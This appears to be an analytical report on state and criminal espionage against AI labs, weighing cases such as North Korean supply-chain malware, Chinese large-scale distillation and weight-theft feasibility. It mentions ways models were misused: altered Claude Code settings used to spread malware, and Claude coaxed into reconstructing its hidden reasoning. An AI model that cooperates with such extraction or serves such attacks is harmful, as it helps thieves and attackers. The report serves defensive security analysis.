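North Korean malware has reached a leading AI lab at least once, apparently by accident. In March 2026 hackers planted malware in axios, a free software component used by a huge number of programs. Google attributed the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group known for stealing cryptocurrency. OpenAI later disclosed that an automated process it used to certify its Mac applications as genuine had downloaded the malicious version. The company found no evidence that the hackers had obtained its users' data or altered its software. Because so many companies use axios, the incident is hardly any evidence that North Korea was interested in OpenAI, but it does show that a lab can be exposed through software it did not write.

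UNC1069 has also increasingly relied on AI at every stage of its cryptocurrency thefts, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*.

In the attacks on cryptocurrency organisations that Reddy described, North Korean hackers altered the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to help spread malware. A coding assistant is useful to a hacker because it can often read files and run commands, and its owner expects it to. Infosecurity Magazine describes a criminal group, UNC6780, whose malware similarly adds or changes files in the hidden folders that coding assistants use, where developers are unlikely to notice them.

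The North Korean hackers wanted cryptocurrency, and Claude Code was a way to get it. The case therefore belongs with the thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges, although a count of attacks that "involve" Anthropic's products would include it.

### False applicants at AI labs

Before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. In *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs*, Constantin (2026) quotes this passage and reports that Anthropic also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they joined.

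The passage does not name a country. North Korea is the obvious suspect because its IT workers apply for remote jobs under false names on a large scale. The AI Incident Database records that Anthropic banned accounts after finding that North Korean operatives had misused Claude in fraudulent employment schemes. Other people also lie about their identity to get a job, including those who secretly hold several jobs at once or live in a country where the company can't hire, and a Chinese spy might do the same.

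If the applicants were North Korean, they were probably after wages, like most such workers. AI labs pay unusually well, so they would attract even someone with no interest in AI.

North Korean IT workers who take jobs for the wages may still steal secrets. In January 2025 the FBI warned that some had copied their employers' code and threatened to publish it unless the employers paid. A worker who got into an AI lab for the salary might also receive new instructions once someone in Pyongyang realised where they were working. The danger to the lab is much the same whatever the worker's original motive.

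Anthropic's warning to investors doesn't cover which jobs the applicants chose or whether any of them were hired. Knowing the jobs would help, because someone who applied for any remote programming job was probably looking for a salary, while someone who repeatedly tried to join the team that trains or stores the models would be much more suspicious.

Constantin also mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room as one of the cases that have drawn attention to state espionage in Silicon Valley. That description does not point to any particular state. A listening device would work well for learning about a lab's plans or research but would be very unlikely to capture its model weights.

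### Iran

The Iranian group APT42, which overlaps with the hackers who targeted the WHO and Gilead in 2020, has used Gemini to prepare its phishing. Google found that the group looked up official email addresses and researched potential business partners to find a believable reason to write. It gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or situation that would get the target to respond. It also used Gemini to translate messages, fix its malware and research ways to exploit software flaws.

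SecurityWeek reported in September 2026 that APT42 was still using AI in this way. Anthropic has also found influence operations from Iran and Russia that used Claude to produce political content.

There is no widely reported Iranian attempt to steal an AI lab's research. Iran's best-known attack on a supplier to the AI industry came in March 2026, during the war with the United States and Israel, when Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Amazon rents computers to AI developers, including Anthropic, but the centres also served banks and many other businesses. The attack gave Iran no technology, and the war explains it better than an interest in AI does.

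### China

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory on distillation that accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying AI models on a very large scale. The agencies say these companies have been distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of their AI development. The companies reached the models partly through "transfer stations", resellers that hide where a request comes from.

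Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot. At its peak, Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

The companies particularly wanted Claude's reasoning, the work a model does before it answers, because it is useful for training. Anthropic's system hides the full reasoning and returns only a reference to it. Moonshot saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text.

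Some details of the advisory are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the two American models came out that August and September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have combined several campaigns. Anthropic's figures support the general accusation, but the agencies may have got some of their evidence from Anthropic, so the two sources may not be independent.

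It is also debatable whether this counts as a state attack. The agencies judged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is much weaker than saying it ordered them, and the companies had an obvious commercial reason to run them. Distillation also gave the companies only an imperfect copy of some of the models' abilities, without the weights.

Chinese spies seem to be interested in AI, among other subjects. Infosecurity Magazine says that UNC6508 specifically targets proprietary AI research, but iTnews' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities* reports that the group's search terms were much broader, covering advanced technology, medical research, military strategy and geopolitical policy. The group was therefore probably collecting several kinds of information from the same networks, as Kimsuky did when it looked for both vaccine research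 and nuclear policy.

Another group, TA419, wanted to know about American AI policy. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the hackers wrote to an analyst at an American think tank, posing as a senior Anthropic employee. They asked for feedback on the military use of Claude, over which Anthropic was then in a public dispute with the Pentagon. From July they posed as two former American officials and invited experts to join a fake AI policy panel or to help with a Senate report on export controls. In later messages they sent malware or tried to obtain passwords.

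The hackers approached fewer than ten people, at think tanks, universities and law firms. Proofpoint concluded that they were interested in how the United States makes policy rather than in stealing technology. They used Anthropic's name as part of their disguise, and there is no sign that they attacked the company. Iran's Charming Kitten used much the same approach in 2020, when it wrote to WHO staff posing as a think-tank expert.

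eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026) gives a rough idea of China's share of state hacking. The security company CrowdStrike attributed more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions at technology companies to hackers linked to China. That leaves up to 42% for everyone else, so other states are clearly hacking technology companies too. But AI labs are a tiny part of that industry, and North Korean hackers often attack technology companies for money.

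### Earlier incidents

Two incidents at OpenAI often come up in discussions of state espionage, but only one has a suspected link to a state. In the other, in early 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives had told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but outsiders could not check for over a year because the breach had not been made public.

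In 2024 a suspected Chinese group that OpenAI calls SweetSpecter emailed malware attachments to the company's staff, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed technical help. OpenAI said its security systems had stopped the emails from reaching employees' work accounts.

The best-proven theft of AI secrets for China's benefit was committed by an employee. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the chips and supercomputers that Google uses for AI. Ding already had access to the files, so he did not need to hack Google's systems.

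### Ways in through suppliers

Many of the attacks reached AI companies' products through third parties. Anthropic reports that hackers have tried to get at restricted models through outside evaluators, early-access programmes for selected users and companies that sell AI services. Evaluators are a particular problem because a lab may have to let them use a model before its release to find out whether it is safe.

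Attackers can also gain access through an AI company's customers. Members of the ShinyHunters criminal group stole API keys from several organisations they had broken into, and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic points out that a stolen key is worth money, provides free computing power and makes the attack look like the work of the key's owner. UNC6780, another criminal group, sells the AI passwords it collects to other criminals. A state could buy them too, and its activity might look to the lab like that of an ordinary customer.

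These methods mostly let a hacker use a model. They would not normally give access to the weights, which stay on computers that the lab or its cloud provider controls. A breach of the cloud provider, or of a contractor whose staff can log in to the lab's internal systems, would be much more dangerous.

### What the hackers were after

| What they sought | Cases | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
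| Weights | Theft of AI models for ransom | Criminals |
| Methods and research | Google's chip and supercomputer files | An employee, for China's benefit |
| | Searches of research institutions' email | UNC6508, linked to China |
| | Distillation of a model's reasoning and other abilities | Chinese companies |
| | Drone vision software | Suspected Russian state hackers |
| Money | Malware in axios; altered Claude Code settings | North Korean hackers |
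| | Perhaps the false job applications | Unknown |
| Policy information | Emails in the name of an Anthropic employee | TA419, linked to China |
| Use of models | Phishing, malware and propaganda made with Gemini or Claude | Russian, North Korean, Iranian and Chinese users, among others |
| | The attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model | Russian-speaking criminals |

No state took the weights of a frontier model in any of these cases. The thefts for ransom took place at technology, health care, drug and media companies in North America and Europe, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Many of the stolen models were probably small ones that companies had adapted for their own work. Still, the thefts show that criminals already consider models worth stealing, and a frontier model would be worth far more.

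The row on the use of models may help explain why the row on weights contains no states. A state that only wants help with phishing or programming doesn't need to steal a model's weights, because it can open an account under a false name or buy access from a reseller. Bans don't stop this for long. In May 2026 Anthropic shut down the accounts behind a platform that gave covert access to Claude to researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, but the operator was back within days.

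A state has more reason to steal a model's weights if the lab has not released the model, or if the state wants to use it for work the lab would refuse or report. The suspected Russian hackers who attacked drone makers could have done the same work without Anthropic seeing it if they had run a stolen copy on their own computers.

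## Where the comparison between vaccines and AI fails

There is much clearer evidence that Russia, North Korea and Iran have used AI models than that they have stolen them. In early 2020, by contrast, no vaccine existed, so a government that wanted one early had to develop it or steal the research. AI also differs from vaccines in other ways, some of which make attacks on AI labs less likely than the vaccine cases suggest, while others make them more likely or more harmful.

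### How badly each state needs AI

In 2020 every government faced the same emergency. Nothing has given them all an equally urgent need for frontier AI, so it is less certain that AI is a priority for these three states. If each of the argument's four steps is 80% likely, the whole argument is about 41% likely to hold. If the chance that AI is a priority is only 40% and the other three stay at 80%, the total drops to about 20%.

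Trend Micro's *2025 APT Report* describes Russia as applying AI to warfare and North Korea as using it to automate the cybercrime that pays for its missiles. Neither purpose necessarily requires the world's best model. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (Ladish and Heim, 2022) pointed out that a state's behaviour depends on what its officials believe about AI, right or wrong. Officials who think human-level AI is far off may not target the labs trying to build it.

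But the need may grow, and intelligence services sometimes act before their leaders recognise it. Soviet spies sent home research on the atomic bomb during the Second World War while Soviet leaders gave it too little attention, according to the historian David Holloway, quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) suggests one reason the need to steal AI models might grow. It divides countries into "producer states", in practice the United States and China, and "dependent states", because frontier models cost too much for most countries to replicate. Russia, Iran and North Korea are dependent states. A foreign supplier can refuse to serve them, but it could not withdraw a model they had stolen.

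### Models that anyone can download

A state that wants a capable AI model can download one for free. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best openly released models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This makes a state less likely to attack a lab, even if the state considers AI a priority.

Chinese distillation may make the free models better still. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its own model, Kimi K3. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reported that Moonshot planned to release K3's weights by 27 July. Hackers in Pyongyang or Tehran who download such a model get some of the benefit of the copying without doing any themselves, but they need computers to run it. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*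 (Shen, 2026) put K3's size at 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model would fill at least 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

For a state that wants help with hacking, free models are a poorer substitute. British and American government institutes tested K3's hacking ability in July. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), one of the tests measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall, while top American models averaged 76.2%.

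The gap looks smaller when measured in time. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, that the best open model for hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The British institute's own estimate was four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). If the gap stays the same, a state that stole the best hacking model today could download an equally good one by next summer. Half a year is short for a weapons programme, but it could be worth a lot to North Korea's cryptocurrency thieves, whom the FBI blames for the Binance theft of October 2026.

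An unreleased model would give a thief a longer lead than a released one. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the incentives to steal such models are strong, though it focuses mainly on China.

Paid or disguised accounts on closed models are another substitute, but the lab can see the requests, and the answers may be unreliable. The American agencies advise labs to "subtly alter" their answers to customers they suspect of distillation, so a disguised customer might train a model on deliberately worsened answers without noticing.

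States have much less reason to steal an ordinary AI model when they can use a substitute, but this does not hold for a model that is exceptionally good at hacking and that its developer has withheld from release.

### How long the secrets stay useful

Vaccine research soon lost its value to a thief, but AI labs keep producing new secrets, which gives a state many more chances to steal them. If a state has a 15% chance of success each year, and the years are independent of each other, its chance of succeeding at least once in five years is about 56%.

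But each stolen secret also loses its value once a better method replaces it or somebody else discovers it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), estimates that some new methods give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. It also reports that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a state that waits two years needs only an eighth as much computing, provided that it has the better methods by then. Waiting is therefore a partial substitute for theft, though not for a state that wants to be among the first.

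In a long contest, a state might also hold back. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* suggests that attackers might get only one chance to steal a model, though Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if they got many. If they get only one, a state might spend years preparing and wait for a model worth using it on. Labs could use those years to improve their security, but they would have to start early. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that protection against the most capable states could take five years of research and development.

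### Small files and large ones

The documents leaked from the European Medicines Agency came to about 900 pages. Anyone could have copied them in moments, but they were not enough to vaccinate a patient. Model weights are much harder to move but much easier to use, so theft is less likely to succeed and more harmful when it does.

How hard it is to steal a model's weights depends on the lab. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that copying them would be trivial for someone with "unthrottled access". A one-terabyte model takes about 22 hours to copy at 100 megabits a second. If the lab limits the connection to one megabit a second, copying takes about three months, which gives the lab time to notice. A 10-megabyte document would take 80 seconds at the slower speed. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold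 its weights.

A state could also be caught if it released a stolen model or sold access to it. Banerjee points out that a lab could train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then identify a stolen copy by typing in the phrase. This would not expose a state that kept the model inside a hacking unit.

Labs also keep their training methods secret, and these are much more like vaccine research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some of the most valuable ideas in AI are simple enough to leak in an overheard phone call. A state without the computers and engineers to use a stolen method could pass it to a better-equipped one, as North Korea might do with its ally Russia.

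For its study, RAND also consulted 20 experts, who thought it highly feasible for every kind of attacker, even the weakest, to get these ideas through spies or careless staff. North Korea's fake recruiters would be well suited to this. They would not even need malware, because job interviewers naturally ask engineers how they solved difficult problems. The comparison with vaccines therefore holds fairly well for methods.

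### Who makes the attacks public

Britain, the United States and Canada accused Russia about five months after the attacks on vaccine research first came to light. Governments have been slower to speak about AI. OpenAI complained publicly about distillation by DeepSeek in January 2025, and the three American agencies published their joint advisory 20 months later.

The present silence about Russia, North Korea and Iran is therefore less reassuring than it would have been for vaccine research in 2020.

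Still, the advisory named six companies and asked AI labs, cloud providers and governments to share what they knew. American agencies are evidently willing to accuse foreigners of copying AI when they want the labs to act, so an equally large campaign by Russian or Iranian hackers would probably become public too. A quiet break-in might stay secret, because a skilled intruder may leave very little evidence, whereas a lab can find distillation in its own customer records.

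### War, sanctions and cheaper hacking

Since 2020, Russia has begun a full-scale war and lost the ability to buy many Western chips openly, and Iran has been at war with the United States and Israel. Both countries now have more use for military AI and fewer legal ways to get it. The threat of new sanctions also deters them less, because they are already under heavy ones. These changes make attacks on AI companies more likely than the vaccine cases alone would suggest.

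The AI companies that states hack may not be the leading labs. Suspected Russian hackers stole AI vision software from a supplier of drone makers, and that software was more useful at the front than a general-purpose model. Sanctions also make it harder for a state to buy large numbers of chips, which limits what it can do with stolen training methods.

Hacking takes less skilled labour than it did in 2020. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, wrote that AI had removed state hackers' advantage in skill. His examples include a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced tools for exploiting software flaws. In 2020, a government had to take skilled people off other work to attack a vaccine developer. If AI does more of the work, a state might attack a lab without considering it very important. Attacks would then be more common, but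 each would be weaker evidence of the state's priorities. More attacks would not necessarily lead to more thefts, because defenders have AI too.

### Atomic bombs, chips and weapons

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. Forecasters therefore have to rely on records of theft from another field. Writers on AI security usually choose the atomic bomb, and rarely vaccines.

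Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* compares the theft of model weights to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos, and warns that poor security could give even North Korea the most advanced AI. In this comparison, weights are a finished product. But Soviet spies stole bomb designs, and the Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* looks more closely at what the spies achieved. Holloway estimated that they saved the Soviet Union two or three years, since it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that they saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen material so laboriously. He accepts that the material "saved much uncertainty". Two spies had supplied the same plutonium design, which reassured the scientists that it was not an American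 trick.

The stolen design also helped the Soviet Union get round a shortage of good uranium ore. The Western allies had tried to buy up the world's best ore, but a plutonium bomb could be made with poorer ore. Stolen AI methods could similarly weaken export controls on chips if they let a state train a good model with fewer chips.

According to the paper, spying will matter less if AI progress comes mainly from building larger models, because a thief can't steal the computers, and more if progress depends on a few clever ideas. Both seem to contribute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate an annual gain of about threefold from better methods and annual growth in computing of about fivefold. The combined growth is about fifteenfold a year, and methods account for about two-fifths of it on a logarithmic scale.

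Spies in AI labs may also have different motives from those in the Manhattan Project. Fewer than 0.1% of the project's employees were Soviet spies, and most of the spies acted out of political conviction. Communism attracted educated people all over the world, but the ideologies of Russia, North Korea and Iran today do not. According to the paper, money and nationalism will probably matter more in AI.

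Ladish and Heim use a broader set of cases, including the Manhattan Project, Chinese hackers' attacks on more than 100 American drone companies and a 2022 theft from the chip designer Nvidia, possibly by teenagers. They chose these as notable failures of security, so the list shows how hard it is to protect valuable information, but not how often states try to steal it. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, a RAND researcher, discusses the SolarWinds hack, by the same Russian group that targeted vaccine research. The hack is a good precedent for how Russia might get into a lab, but is little evidence of whether Russia wants to.

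The atomic comparison has also led to a dispute about policy. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which considers a national AI project, judges that the labs' security is far too weak to stop determined states. A 2025 article in War on the Rocks agrees that companies cannot defend themselves against such states, but it doubts that a full Manhattan Project is necessary and proposes stricter rules for more dangerous models.

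Semiconductors may be a closer match to AI than bombs or vaccines, because they are a civilian technology that has military uses and improves every year. The Soviet Union copied American chips for decades and remained years behind. In March 2024 South Korea's intelligence service said that North Korean hackers had stolen designs and facility photographs from two makers of chip manufacturing equipment. The agency thought North Korea might be preparing to make its own chips because sanctions prevented it from buying them. In July 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a former employee of the chip companies ASML and NXP to three years in prison for passing information to someone in Russia.

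The forecast for AI labs depends heavily on which of these records a forecaster uses.

| Reference class | When attacks would come | Most likely route | Benefit to the thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine research in 2020 | In a burst, within months of an urgent need | Phishing and known software flaws | None proven |
| Defence research | Steadily, for many years | Fake recruiters, servers and suppliers | Plausible, but mostly unproven |
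| The atomic bomb | Early, perhaps before leaders take an interest | Employees | Up to two or three years, or only greater certainty |
| Semiconductors | Steadily, and more under sanctions | Hackers and employees | Some help, but no lasting lead |

A lab that planned only for the vaccine pattern would watch for phishing after each major release and might overlook spies among its own staff, while planning only for the atomic pattern could lead it to watch its staff and overlook phishing. For these three states, attacks on defence research and semiconductor technology are probably better guides to how long attacks would last, because sanctions give them a continuing reason to steal both.

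### Which claims the cases support

In the table below, a set of cases supports a claim if it makes the claim more likely, even if it falls well short of proof.

| Claim about AI labs | Supported by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A state that badly wants AI research will try to steal it | Both | All three states have targeted research they needed |
| Attempts could begin within months of a decision | Vaccine cases | Existing groups changed targets quickly in 2020 |
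| Attempts would continue for years | Defence cases | North Korea's known thefts span more than a decade |
| Hackers would deceive staff and exploit known software flaws | Both | They used these methods against both kinds of target |
| Organisations around the labs are targets too | Both | Hackers attacked a drug regulator and suppliers of drone parts |
| A state might send someone to watch employees | Defence cases | American prosecutors allege that Russia did this in Palo Alto |
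| Frontier AI is already a priority for these states | Neither | Past interest in vaccines and weapons can't establish this |
| A state would steal a model even if a similar one were free | Neither | No case involved a free substitute of nearly equal quality |
| Hackers could take the weights from a leading lab | Neither | The Oregon theft shows only that they can move that much data |
| Stolen methods would help a state build better models | Neither | The best evidence that theft helps comes from East Germany |
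| Public accusations would stop the attacks | Neither | Attempts on vaccine developers continued after July 2020 |
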